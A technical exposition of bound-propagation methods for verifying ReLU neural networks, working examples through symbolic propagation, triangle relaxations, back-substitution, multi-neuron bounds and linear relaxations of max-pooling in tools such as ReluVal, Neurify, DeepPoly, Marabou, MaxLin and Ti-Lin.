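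Every range is the same as with interval propagation. The verifier had the right expressions before the first ReLU layer, but it replaced both with constants, so x2 no longer cancels when the verifier adds h1 and h2. The upper bound on s stays at 4, and r stays undecided. Neurify avoids this with a linear relaxation, which bounds an undecided ReLU from above by a sloping line instead of a constant.

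*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* takes another way out.

In this 2019 paper, the verifier introduces a new variable for the output of any ReLU that it has not proved active, and later expressions can contain that variable alongside the inputs. This helps when a later sum depends on the same undecided neuron through two paths. Suppose h1 is such a variable, one neuron computes h1 + 1, another computes h1 + 2, and a third subtracts the first from the second. The result is always 1, and the verifier finds this because h1 cancels. ReluVal uses only the ranges of the first two neurons, [1, 3] and [2, 4], so it gets [−1, 3].

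However, introducing new variables does not tighten the bounds on s. With one variable for h1 and another for h2, each in [0, 2], the sum still ranges over [0, 4] because neither variable is linked to x1 and x2. Kern and colleagues add that every new variable makes the expressions longer and increases the computation needed for propagation.

### Why the bounds are sound and never looser than intervals

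In the example network, symbolic bounds were only as tight as interval bounds, but they are never looser. Wang and colleagues state that the true range lies inside the symbolic range, which lies inside the interval range, and give a short argument for it. Induction over the layers gives a full proof.

Let v be a neuron's true value and [l, u] its range by interval propagation. The claim is that two statements hold for every neuron, at every point of the box:

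- (a) L ≤ v ≤ U
- (b) l ≤ L and U ≤ u

Statement (a) ensures that the bounds are sound. Statement (b) means that the minimum of L is at least l and the maximum of U is at most u, so the symbolic range fits inside the interval range.

**Inputs.** L, U and v are all equal to xi, and l and u are the limits of the box, so both statements hold.

For a weighted sum, we assume that (a) and (b) hold for the earlier neurons. Multiplying (a) by a positive weight w gives w·Lk ≤ w·vk ≤ w·Uk. A negative weight reverses the inequalities, giving w·Uk ≤ w·vk ≤ w·Lk. Adding all the terms and the bias gives (a) for the sum. For (b), interval propagation builds its lower bound from w·lk for positive weights and w·uk for negative ones. These are at most w·Lk and w·Uk, the terms that make up the new L. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers the upper bound.

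**ReLUs.** Interval propagation turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

1. If the ReLU is inactive, v is never positive and the output is 0, which proves (a). For (b), l is at most v and so at most 0. The new interval therefore starts at 0, and it contains the 0 that both expressions have become.
2. If the ReLU is active, the output equals v and the expressions do not change, so (a) still holds. L is at least l by assumption and at least 0 by the definition of this case, so it is at least max(0, l). U is at most u, hence at most max(0, u).
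3. If the ReLU is undecided, the rules above already give (a). For (b), the minimum of L is negative and l is no larger, so the interval also starts at 0. The new upper expression is either U or the maximum of U, and neither exceeds u.

Both statements therefore hold in every layer up to the output.

The third case also explains why ReluVal sets L to 0. Keeping L would preserve (a) but could break (b), because L may be negative at some points while the interval starts at 0. Neurify's lower expression can fall below 0, as Liu and colleagues point out, so this guarantee does not hold for Neurify.

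The proof assumes exact arithmetic. ReluVal rounds its bounds outward to allow for floating-point errors.

### Time and memory

With n inputs, each expression has n + 1 coefficients, so a layer of m neurons needs 2·m·(n + 1) numbers for its lower and upper expressions. The verifier needs to store these only for the current and previous layers, so the memory for expressions doesn't grow with the network's depth.

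Between two layers of m neurons, the verifier uses each of the m² weights once for L and once for U, each time multiplying it by the n + 1 coefficients of an expression. This takes 2·m²·(n + 1) multiplications, compared with 2·m² for interval propagation, which has one number in place of each expression. Concretizing takes only a small multiple of m·(n + 1) operations per layer. The first layer needs almost no computation because its expressions are just its weights and biases.

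Symbolic propagation therefore takes about n + 1 times as long as interval propagation. The figures below come from applying these formulas to the two kinds of network on which Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal. These are ACAS Xu and a network with two hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 |
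| Neurons per hidden layer | 50 | 512 |
| Coefficients stored per hidden layer | 600 | about 804,000 |
| Multiplications between two hidden layers, symbolic | 30,000 | about 412 million |
| The same, with intervals | 5,000 | about 524,000 |

Even 412 million multiplications are not many for a modern processor, especially in matrix products, which ReluVal computes with a fast library. But when the first result is too loose, ReluVal may have to repeat the pass for thousands of smaller boxes, so the time for a single pass matters.

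The single pass is an advantage over back-substitution, which rewrites a neuron's bound in terms of earlier and earlier layers until it depends only on the inputs. According to Kern and colleagues, the number of passes back-substitution needs grows quadratically with the number of layers.

### When the method pays

Symbolic propagation works best when few ReLUs are undecided. Wang and colleagues prove in the Neurify paper that if no ReLU in the earlier layers is undecided, a neuron's L and U both equal its exact pre-activation as a function of the inputs. If no ReLU in the whole network is undecided, the computed output range is the true range.

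A smaller box makes this more likely. If x1 in the example network ranges only over [0.5, 1] and x2 over [−0.5, 0.5], neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 is ever negative. Both ReLUs are then active, so s is exactly 2·x1 and its range is [1, 2]. Interval propagation gives the wider range [0, 3] on the same box. ReluVal relies on this effect when it bisects the input box.

The number of inputs affects the width of the bounds as well as the time per pass. The width of an expression's range is twice the sum of |ai|·ri, which has one term for every input that varies. If 784 pixels can each change a little, the terms can add up to a wide range, and more ReLUs become undecided. Bisecting one pixel's range removes only a small part of that width. ReluVal handled the five inputs of ACAS Xu efficiently, but in the Neurify experiments it always timed out on the MNIST networks once each pixel could change by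 5 or more.

An undecided ReLU also tends to make ReLUs in later layers undecided. It widens the gap between L and U in those layers, and a wider range is more likely to include 0. Wang and colleagues observe that undecided ReLUs become more frequent in deeper layers. So an undecided ReLU near the input usually loosens the bounds more than one near the output, which few expressions depend on.

A verifier can detect that the method has failed by counting the upper expressions that have become constants. If most of them have, few input terms remain to cancel in later layers. Once every expression in a layer is a constant, all later expressions are constants too, and the verifier is doing interval propagation while storing n zero coefficients for every bound. The example network reaches this point after its first ReLU layer.

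## Replacing an undecided ReLU by linear bounds

ReluVal drops x1 and x2 from its symbolic bounds in the example network because it bounds each undecided ReLU from above by a constant. A sloping line can be a sound upper bound too, and it keeps the inputs in the expression, where they can cancel in later layers. The verifier needs only the range of the ReLU's pre-activation to find such a line.

### The triangle relaxation

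Let y = ReLU(x), where x lies in [l, u], l is negative and u is positive. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Every point on it satisfies three linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because y is the larger of 0 and x. The third comes from the straight line that joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has slope u/(u − l). The graph is convex, so it never goes above this line. The gap is largest at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line is at −lu/(u − l).

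The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so they are called the triangle relaxation. Any convex region that contains the graph must contain these corners and therefore the whole triangle, so no other linear inequalities on x and y alone can be tighter for the same l and u.

Ehlers's verifier Planet passes all three inequalities for every undecided ReLU to a linear-program solver. Wang and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on how accurate l and u are, and that Ehlers estimated them by interval propagation. For example, if the true range of a pre-activation is [−1, 1] but interval propagation gives [−3, 3], the upper line at x = 0 is at 1.5 instead of 0.5. The ReLU outputs 0 at that point, so the upper line is three times as far off.

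### Keeping one lower line

Symbolic propagation stores one lower and one upper expression per neuron. The sloping line provides the upper one, but the triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Keeping both would soon take too much memory, because a sum of k undecided ReLUs would have 2^k lower expressions, one for each combination of sides. For this reason, DeepPoly, the tool Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, allows only one lower line per neuron.

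The verifier can use any line αx with α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound on the output y. The bound holds because y equals x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, and αx is no larger in either case. It also follows from the triangle's two lower sides, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, by adding α times the first inequality to (1 − α) times the second.

The tools of 2018 and 2019 chose α in two different ways:

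- **Parallel lines.** Neurify sets α to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. So does Fast-Lin, which *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced at about the same time, and whose relaxation Wang and colleagues call similar to theirs.
- **0 or 1.** DeepPoly uses α = 0 if u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), has essentially the same rule for ReLUs. CROWN lets every neuron have its own pair of lines, which includes Fast-Lin as a special case, and also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

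### Area and largest error

The reason for choosing 0 or 1 is to make the region between the two lines as small as possible. At x = l, the vertical distance between the upper line and αx is −αl. At x = u, it is u − αu. The region is a trapezium of width u − l with these two distances as its parallel sides, so its area is

(u − l)/2 · (u − α(u + l)).

Substituting the possible slopes gives the areas below. The last two columns are for a pre-activation in [−1, 3], and "largest error" means the greatest distance between the lower line and the ReLU.

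| Lower line | Area | Largest error | Area for [−1, 3] | Largest error for [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | u(u − l)/2 | u | 6 | 3 |
| α = 1 | −l(u − l)/2 | −l | 2 | 1 |
| α = u/(u − l) | −lu | −lu/(u − l) | 3 | 0.75 |

The area formula is linear in α, so the area is smallest at one end of the interval from 0 to 1. If u is larger than −l, the area shrinks as α grows, so α = 1 is best. If u is smaller than −l, α = 0 is best. If they are equal, every α gives the same area. The better of α = 0 and α = 1 therefore never gives a larger area than any other line αx, including the parallel line.

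The parallel line, by contrast, minimizes the largest error among lower lines, as Wang and colleagues prove. The upper line has height m = −lu/(u − l) at x = 0 and meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. If a lower line were less than m below the ReLU at both ends, it would be less than m below the upper line everywhere in between. At x = 0 it would then be above 0, the ReLU's output there, so it would not be a lower bound.

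Both criteria consider a single ReLU in isolation, but the goal is tight bounds on later neurons. Take y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 3] again, where the area rule gives α = 1. If the next neuron computes y itself, its lower bound is −1 with α = 1 and 0 with α = 0. If it computes y − x, its lower bound is 0 with α = 1, which is exact, and −3 with α = 0. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron, which neither the area nor the largest error reflects. If later bounds use only the neuron's upper line, α has no effect on them.

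### The example network

In the example network, the pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2]. The upper line for this range is 0.5 times the pre-activation plus 1, so:

- h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1
- h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1

Adding these gives s ≤ x1 + 2, because x2 cancels. This bound has a maximum of 3 over the box, whereas interval propagation and ReluVal both give 4.

The lower bound depends on α. Adding α(x1 + x2) and α(x1 − x2) gives s ≥ 2α·x1, whose minimum is −2α. Since u = −l, the linear bounds enclose an area of 4 for every α, but the resulting bounds on s differ. The table also shows the lower bounds for a later neuron that computes s − x1 or s − 2·x1.

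| α | Lower expression for s | Lower bound on s | on s − x1 | on s − 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1/2 | x1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2·x1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| True minimum | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each slope is exact for one of the three neurons and loose for the other two.

Interval propagation gives s ≥ 0, so with α = 1/2 or α = 1 the relaxation has a tighter upper bound than interval propagation but a looser lower bound. A verifier should therefore compute both ranges and intersect them, which gives [0, 3] for every α.

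Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly with the same two ReLUs and get [0, 3] with α = 0. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) break the tie with α = 1 instead and still get [0, 3] because they keep the best bound found at any stage.

When DeepPoly uses α = 1 for a ReLU, Singh and colleagues record l as the output's numerical lower bound instead of 0, even though the output is never negative. They require the numerical range to contain everything the two symbolic bounds allow, and the line y = x allows negative values. Zhong and colleagues record 0, which is tighter and still valid for the neuron.

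With s ≤ 3, the pre-activation 3.5 − s is at least 0.5, so r is active on the whole box and can never be 0. The verifier therefore answers the query without splitting. This derivation doesn't depend on the query, unlike the backward reasoning of constraint-level tightening. If r feeds further layers, the verifier can replace its ReLU constraint with the linear equation r = 3.5 − s from the start, which leaves two undecided ReLUs instead of three.

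The computed range for r is now [0.5, 3.5], compared with a true range of [1.5, 3.5]. The remaining error doesn't matter for this query, but it would if the first constant in r were 2.5 instead of 3.5. The pre-activation would then have a true minimum of 0.5 but a computed minimum of −0.5, so r would stay undecided.

### Relaxing the lower and upper expressions separately

In deeper layers, a pre-activation is bounded by two different expressions, L below and U above. Neurify treats L and U as if they were the inputs of two separate ReLUs, each with its own range. This gives tighter bounds than using the linear bounds for the overall range, from the minimum of L to the maximum of U, for both.

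1. If the minimum of U is at least 0, Neurify keeps U. If it is negative, U becomes uU(U − lU)/(uU − lU), where lU and uU are the minimum and maximum of U.
2. If the maximum of L is at most 0, L becomes 0. If it is positive, L becomes uL·L/(uL − lL), where lL and uL are the minimum and maximum of L.

These rules for undecided ReLUs are sound because a larger input never gives a smaller output. The true pre-activation is at most U, so the output is at most ReLU(U), which is at most the upper line for U's own range. The argument for L is the same with the inequalities reversed.

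The earlier neuron t = ReLU(g − 2·h1) shows the gain. With ReluVal's bounds for h1, its pre-activation has L = x1 − 2.5 and U = x1 + 1.5. U is never negative, so it stays unchanged and equals 0.5 at x1 = −1. The upper line for the overall range, [−3.5, 2.5], would turn U into (2.5/6)·(x1 + 5), which is about 1.67 at x1 = −1. Both versions have the same maximum, 2.5 at x1 = 1, but keeping U unchanged gives a tighter upper bound for a later neuron that subtracts x1.

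### Forward propagation and back-substitution

Like ReluVal, Neurify carries expressions of the inputs forward through the network. DeepPoly and CROWN use back-substitution. They keep each neuron's bounds in terms of the previous layer. To bound a new neuron, they rewrite its expression layer by layer until only inputs remain.

In the example network, the two pre-activations are p1 = x1 + x2 and p2 = x1 − x2. To find an upper bound on s = h1 + h2, the verifier replaces h1 and h2 by their upper lines, then replaces p1 and p2 by their definitions. For the lower bound it uses the lower lines, with α = 1 here.

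| Expressed in | Upper expression | Maximum | Lower expression | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | h1 + h2 | 4 | h1 + h2 | 0 |
| p1, p2 | 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 2 | 4 | p1 + p2 | −4 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 2 | 3 | 2·x1 | −2 |

The verifier can concretize at every stage, using the known ranges of the variables in that row, and keep the tightest upper and lower bounds. Here the upper bound comes from the last row and the lower bound from the first. For a term with a negative coefficient, the verifier substitutes the opposite bounding line, as in forward propagation.

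*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes substitution as a trade-off. Replacing a ReLU by a line can only loosen the expression, but the verifier can then concretize it over a more exact set of values. In the table, the first row wrongly treats h1 and h2 as independent, while the last row treats only x1 and x2 that way, and they are in fact independent.

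With only one ReLU layer before s, forward propagation gives the same expressions. The expressions differ when two later neurons share an undecided ReLU. Let t1 = ReLU(h1 + 1) and t2 = ReLU(h1 + 2), and suppose the next neuron computes t2 − t1. Both new ReLUs are active, so t2 − t1 is always 1. With α = 1/2, forward propagation proceeds as follows.

1. h1 lies between 0.5·(x1 + x2) and 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1.
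2. t1 lies between 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 2.
3. t2 lies between 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 2 and 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 3.
4. The lower bound of t2 minus the upper bound of t1 is 0, and the upper bound of t2 minus the lower bound of t1 is 2.

The computed range is [0, 2]. The inputs cancel, but the verifier has used the upper line for h1 in one place and the lower line in the other, as if h1 had two values at once. Kern and colleagues identify this as the weakness of forward propagation, which keeps the value of each input consistent but doesn't do the same for hidden neurons.

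Back-substitution writes t2 − t1 as (h1 + 2) − (h1 + 1), which is 1. The variable h1 cancels before the verifier has to replace it by a line, so the result is exact. In general, back-substitution collects all occurrences of a neuron into one coefficient and then uses only one of that neuron's two lines.

This takes more computation. Zhong and colleagues consider a network with n layers of weighted sums and at most N neurons in each. Rewriting one layer's expressions through one earlier layer multiplies two N × N matrices, which takes time proportional to N³. The k-th layer needs about k such steps, and the verifier must start again for every layer, so the total time grows as n²·N³. Forward propagation takes only one step per layer, with the running time worked out earlier for ReluVal.

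Back-substitution gets slower relative to forward propagation as networks get deeper. By these formulas, bounding the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network takes about 150,000 multiplications with forward propagation and about 2.6 million with back-substitution. For the MNIST network from the ReluVal tests, both need about the same number because it has only one hidden layer. Zhong and colleagues report that DeepPoly took around 40 hours on their machine to analyse one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. Their own tool summarizes blocks of layers so that it can substitute through a whole block in one step. This loses some precision, raising an output's upper bound from 5.5 to 6 in their example network.

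Forward methods can also avoid giving h1 two values. With parallel lines, h1 equals 0.5·(x1 + x2) + e, where e is an unknown error between 0 and 1. If the verifier keeps e as an extra variable, e cancels in t2 − t1 and the result is again exactly 1. Kern and colleagues note that such methods work only with parallel lines. Fresh variables, which stand for the outputs of selected ReLUs, don't have this restriction. The verifier stores the symbolic bounds of each fresh variable and substitutes them at the end, so two fresh variables for h1 and h2 would still give s ≤ x1 + 2. But a fresh variable in a later layer hides the earlier variables it depends on, which then can't cancel with other terms.

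Back-substitution can't use Neurify's separate ranges for L and U. Kern and colleagues combine those ranges with DeepPoly's choice between 0 and 1 for the slope of the lower bound, using a forward method that introduces fresh variables.

### The limit of relaxing each neuron alone

None of these methods lowers the upper bound on s to its true value of 2, not even a linear-program solver that uses all three sides of both triangles. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both pre-activations equal 1, so both ReLUs output 1 and s is 2. But the upper lines allow h1 and h2 to be 1.5 each, so the solver finds s = 3.

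Changing α can't tighten the upper bound on s, because that bound doesn't use the lower lines. More generally, every inequality y ≥ αx follows from the triangle, so no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program does with the same ranges l and u. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

Zelazny and colleagues explain the gap with these same two ReLUs. The upper line for h1 equals the ReLU only where x1 + x2 is −2 or 2, at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1) of the input box. At both corners x1 − x2 is 0, so the upper line for h2 is 1 too high. At the other two corners, the line for h2 equals its ReLU and the line for h1 is 1 too high. Each line is as low as it can be for its own ReLU, but their sum is at least 1 too high everywhere. So x1 + 1 is also a sound upper bound on s, and its maximum is 2.

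Their tool, DeepMIP, looks for such gaps during back-substitution. After replacing a layer of ReLUs by lines, it uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest total error of that layer and subtracts it from the upper bound. For s, the smallest total error is 1, so the bound drops from 3 to 2. These problems are fairly easy because each contains only one layer of ReLUs, but bounding a neuron in layer k requires solving k of them. A faster version, MiniMIP, solves only the last problem, in which the expression is a sum of ReLUs of weighted sums of the inputs.

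### Optimizing the slopes

The lower slopes still affect other bounds, and a verifier doesn't have to set them by a fixed rule. Since every α between 0 and 1 is sound, it can adjust the slopes numerically to improve the bound it needs. It can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Zelazny and colleagues choose their slopes this way, following an earlier method called α-CROWN.

In the example network, this optimization would give α = 0 for the lower bound on s, α = 1/2 for the one on s − x1, and α = 1 for the one on s − 2·x1. A rule that only allows 0 and 1 would exclude the 1/2. Different bounds can also use different slopes for the same ReLU, because each bound is calculated separately.

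Better slopes in early layers may also tighten the ranges of later pre-activations, which makes the later triangles smaller or settles some of those ReLUs. The bound can then be tighter than the one from a linear program that uses the old ranges. But for fixed ranges the barrier remains, and in the example network no slope brings the upper bound on s below 3.

### Bounds on several neurons together

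To get past the barrier, the verifier needs inequalities that involve more than one ReLU. For h1 and h2, one such multi-neuron bound is

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 1.

The right-hand side equals x1 + 1, so s is at most 2, which is its exact maximum. The inequality holds because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can't both be 2 in the box. It does not follow from the separate ranges of p1 and p2, because if both could be 2, the left side would be 4 and the right side 3. A method that generates multi-neuron bounds therefore has to account for how the pre-activations depend on each other. It also has to choose which of the many groups of neurons to examine.

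Computing such bounds for every neuron is slow. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few neurons and use single-neuron lines for the rest. Their method, which they built into Marabou, repeats four steps until the bounds stop improving or it reaches a set number of repetitions.

1. **Compute single-neuron bounds.** The program runs DeepPoly. If the bounds already contradict the query, it stops with UNSAT.
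2. **Select neurons.** For each undecided neuron, it estimates how wide the output range would remain if the neuron's phase were known, and averages this into a score. It then takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons in the layer with the highest total score.
3. **Generate inequalities.** It forms combinations of the selected neurons with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 and looks for the tightest constant it can prove for each.
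4. **Tighten the ranges.** It adds the new inequalities to a linear relaxation of the network and solves linear programs to get new numerical bounds, going through the layers first forward and then backward.

The scores in step 2 come from an existing rule for choosing which neuron to split. Shmuel and Katz argue that such rules are already meant to find neurons whose single-neuron relaxation is too loose, so the same neurons are good candidates for joint bounds.

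The number of selected neurons has to stay small because d neurons give 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations that involve at least two of them. That is 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the program uses the slopes of the upper lines in one set of inequalities and the slopes of the lower lines in another.

The program first calculates the constant in step 3 from the single-neuron lines. It then tries every combination of phases for the selected ReLUs. The selected ReLUs are exactly linear in each combination, so the program can prove a tighter constant there. The loosest of these constants is valid for the whole box because every input belongs to at least one combination.

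The example network is small enough to do this by hand. With both coefficients equal to 1 and both upper lines having slope 0.5, the program finds the smallest constant d such that h1 + h2 − 0.5·p1 − 0.5·p2 ≤ d. The single-neuron lines give d = 2. The phases give the following.

| h1 | h2 | Left-hand side | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x2 | 1 |
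| inactive | active | −x2 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | −x1 | 1 |

The loosest constant is 1, so s ≤ x1 + 1, and the upper bound on s is 2.

This examines the same four cases as splitting both ReLUs, but the verifier combines the results into one inequality and continues with a single problem instead of searching each case separately. Shmuel and Katz consider solving the optimization problems too slow to do at every node of the search, so they use the method once, before the first split, and return to DeepPoly after that.

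## Bounding the max function

A good linear relaxation is harder to find for a max constraint, y = max(x1, ..., xn), than for a ReLU, because the max compares several numbers with each other, whereas a ReLU compares one number with zero.

Most max constraints come from the max-pooling layers of image networks, which Ehlers says are meant to find the strongest signal in each window of neurons.

Properties about the largest output can also contain a max. A classifier keeps its label if that label's score exceeds the maximum of the other scores, and a verifier could add this maximum to the network as an extra neuron. In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues avoid the extra max by bounding the difference between the label's score and each other score, much as Neurify does. This approach does not work for max-pooling, because later layers use the value of the maximum itself.

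### Why max is harder to relax

A max over n inputs has n linear cases, while a ReLU has two. The graph of a ReLU lies in a plane, and its tightest relaxation is a triangle when the input can be either positive or negative. The graph of a max lies in n + 1 dimensions. The lower side of its tightest relaxation is just the inequalities y ≥ xi, but the upper side can consist of several planes, which depend on the ranges of all the inputs.

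Take two inputs p and q that each range over [−2, 2]. The upper side then has two planes:

- y ≤ 2
- y ≤ p + q + 2

Each plane equals the max at three corners of the square, and together they match the max at all four. Therefore, no sound linear upper bound can be lower than both planes at any point. But symbolic propagation normally keeps only one upper expression per neuron, so it must use one of these planes or a mixture such as 0.5p + 0.5q + 2.

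### The early bounds

Let li and ui be the lower and upper limits of input xi. Input xi dominates if li ≥ uj for every other input xj. In that case y equals xi, so the verifier can copy the symbolic bounds of xi to y without losing precision. The early tools differ in what they do when no input dominates.

**DeepPoly** takes the input xk with the largest lower limit and uses

xk ≤ y ≤ max ui.

Both bounds are sound, because the maximum is never below any input and never above the largest upper limit. For x1 in [1, 4] and x2 in [2, 3], they give x2 ≤ y ≤ 4. Because the upper bound is a constant, it has no input terms that could cancel in later layers.

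**Planet** gives its linear solver y ≥ xi for every input, plus one upper inequality that contains all of them:

y ≤ Σ(xi − li) + max li.

To prove the upper inequality, suppose xk is the largest input, so that y = xk. No term xi − li is negative, so the sum is at least xk − lk. The largest lower limit is at least lk. The right-hand side is therefore at least (xk − lk) + lk = xk = y.

Ehlers calls these the tightest linear constraints possible for a max. That holds only if the inputs have no upper limits. With p and q in [−2, 2], the inequality allows y = 6 at p = q = 2, where the maximum is 2.

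**Rewriting through ReLUs** uses the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and then relaxes the ReLU with its usual lines.

A ReLU is the max of x and the constant 0, so the first two rules apply to it. Suppose x ranges over [l, u] and the ReLU is undecided. DeepPoly's max rule gives 0 ≤ y ≤ u, which is how ReluVal bounds an undecided ReLU in the first layer. Planet's rule gives y ≤ x − l. This line is steeper than the triangle's upper line, u(x − l)/(u − l), and lies above it everywhere except at x = l. Both tools therefore bound a max more loosely than they bound a ReLU.

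### A worked example

Let p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and let m = max(p, q). Suppose the next neuron computes m − x1. Since m equals x1 + |x2|, the true range of m − x1 is [0, 1].

The verifier has bounds of [−2, 2] for both p and q. To use the ReLU rewriting, m = q + ReLU(p − q), it must also bound p − q. Subtracting the two intervals gives [−4, 4], while subtracting the expressions gives 2·x2, which lies in [−2, 2]. The upper line of the ReLU is 0.5(p − q) + 2 for the wider range and 0.5(p − q) + 1 for the narrower one. With slope 1/2, the lower line is 0.5(p − q) for both ranges.

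| Method | Upper expression for m | The same in the inputs | Range of m − x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's constant | 2 | 2 | [−1, 3] |
| Planet's inequalities | p + q + 2 | 2·x1 + 2 | [0, 3] |
| ReLU rewriting, p − q in [−4, 4] | 0.5p + 0.5q + 2 | x1 + 2 | [0, 2] |
| ReLU rewriting, p − q in [−2, 2] | 0.5p + 0.5q + 1 | x1 + 1 | [0, 1] |

DeepPoly's lower bound of −1 on m − x1 comes from keeping only one lower expression for m. Since p and q have the same lower limit, the verifier may choose either. If it chooses p, then m − x1 is bounded below by x2, which can be −1. If it chooses q, the bound is −x2, which can also be −1. Planet keeps both m ≥ p and m ≥ q. Averaging these inequalities gives m ≥ x1, so Planet's linear solver finds the exact lower bound of 0.

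A linear solver that had both Planet's inequality and the constant bound m ≤ 2 could average those too, giving m ≤ x1 + 2, the same as the rewriting with interval bounds. No method that knows only the separate ranges of p and q can prove a bound below 2 at x1 = 0, because those ranges allow p = 2 and q = −2, which give m = 2 and x1 = (p + q)/2 = 0. The network can't produce this combination, since it would need x2 = 2. The last row is exact because the range [−2, 2] for p − q excludes it.

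### More than two inputs

The rewriting works well here because it needs only one comparison, in which x1 cancels. A 2 × 2 window needs three comparisons, and their errors add up.

Take four unrelated inputs a, b, c and d, each in [0, 1], and pair them as in a knockout tournament. The difference a − b lies in [−1, 1], so the first pair has the upper expression 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. The second pair has the same expression in c and d. The difference between the two winners now appears to lie in [−1.5, 1.5], and relaxing the last ReLU gives

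y ≤ 0.25(a + b + c + d) + 1.25.

This bound reaches 2.25, although the maximum of four numbers in [0, 1] never exceeds 1. DeepPoly's constant is exactly 1.

The order of the comparisons also affects the error. The difference between two inputs that rise and fall together has a narrow range, so comparing them first adds little error. Rewriting the network before the analysis means choosing the pairs before knowing these ranges.

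### Which early tools supported max

| Tool | Treatment of max |
|---|---|
| Reluplex (2017) | none; the user has to rewrite each max through ReLUs |
| Planet (2017) | own constraint, with one phase per input and the linear inequalities above |
| ReluVal and Neurify (2018) | propagation rules for weighted sums and ReLUs only |
| DeepPoly (2019) | own propagation rule, with one lower expression and a constant upper bound |
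| Marabou (2019) | own constraint, with repairs, case splits and constraint-level tightening |

The first version of Marabou also had symbolic bound tightening, taken from ReluVal. Published descriptions don't make clear whether it covered max constraints or only ReLUs. ReluVal had no rule for max, and Wu and colleagues call the first version's network-level reasoning limited. These facts suggest that the tightening skipped max, but they don't prove it. If it did skip max, Marabou would still have been sound and complete, because its constraint-level rules and case splits handled max. It would only have lost the symbolic expressions at every pooling layer.

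Marabou 2.0 puts the lower half of the relaxation into the linear equations from the start. For y = max(x1, x2), Wu and colleagues add the variables a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2 and require both to be at least 0. A case split then adds either a1 ≤ 0 or a2 ≤ 0. Wu and colleagues list seven network-level analyses, of which DeepPoly's is the default, but do not specify which of them handle max.

### Tighter bounds for max-pooling

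Overlapping groups of researchers later developed two tools to find a better single upper expression. Xiao, Ma and colleagues presented MaxLin in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), and Xiao, Chen and colleagues presented Ti-Lin in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2025). Ti-Lin is the older idea, since it already appeared in a 2022 preprint with the same title as the 2025 paper.

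Ti-Lin minimizes the volume between the linear lower and upper bounds over the box of input ranges. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the best upper bound is the sound one with the lowest value there.

Number the inputs so that u1 ≥ u2 ≥ u3 and so on, and suppose no input dominates. Consider the corner of the box where x1 is at its upper limit, x2 is at its lower limit and all other inputs are at their upper limits. The maximum there is u1. At the opposite corner it is u2. The centre lies halfway between these corners, so any sound linear upper bound must be at least (u1 + u2)/2 at the centre. Ti-Lin reaches this value by passing through the max at both corners:

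- If x1 has the largest lower limit and l1 ≥ u3, then y ≤ x1 + (x2 − l2)·(u2 − l1)/(u2 − l2).
- If x2 has the largest lower limit and l2 ≥ u3, then y ≤ x2 + (x1 − l1)·(u1 − l2)/(u1 − l1).
- Otherwise, y ≤ u3 + (x1 − l1)·(u1 − u3)/(u1 − l1) + (x2 − l2)·(u2 − u3)/(u2 − l2).

MaxLin has a single formula when no input dominates, and it contains only x1:

y ≤ u2 + (x1 − l1)·(u1 − u2)/(u1 − l1).

For the lower bound, both tools use the input whose range has the highest midpoint, whereas DeepPoly uses the one with the largest lower limit. For max(x, 0) with x in [l, u], the midpoint rule gives a lower bound of x if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller. This is the same as DeepPoly's area rule for ReLUs, which DeepPoly doesn't apply to max.

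For inputs with ranges [1, 4] and [2, 3], the table compares the values of the upper bounds at three points of the box.

| Upper bound | x1 = 1, x2 = 2 | Centre: 2.5, 2.5 | x1 = 4, x2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| DeepPoly: 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Planet: x1 + x2 − 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| MaxLin: 3 + (x1 − 1)/3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ti-Lin: x2 + 2(x1 − 1)/3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

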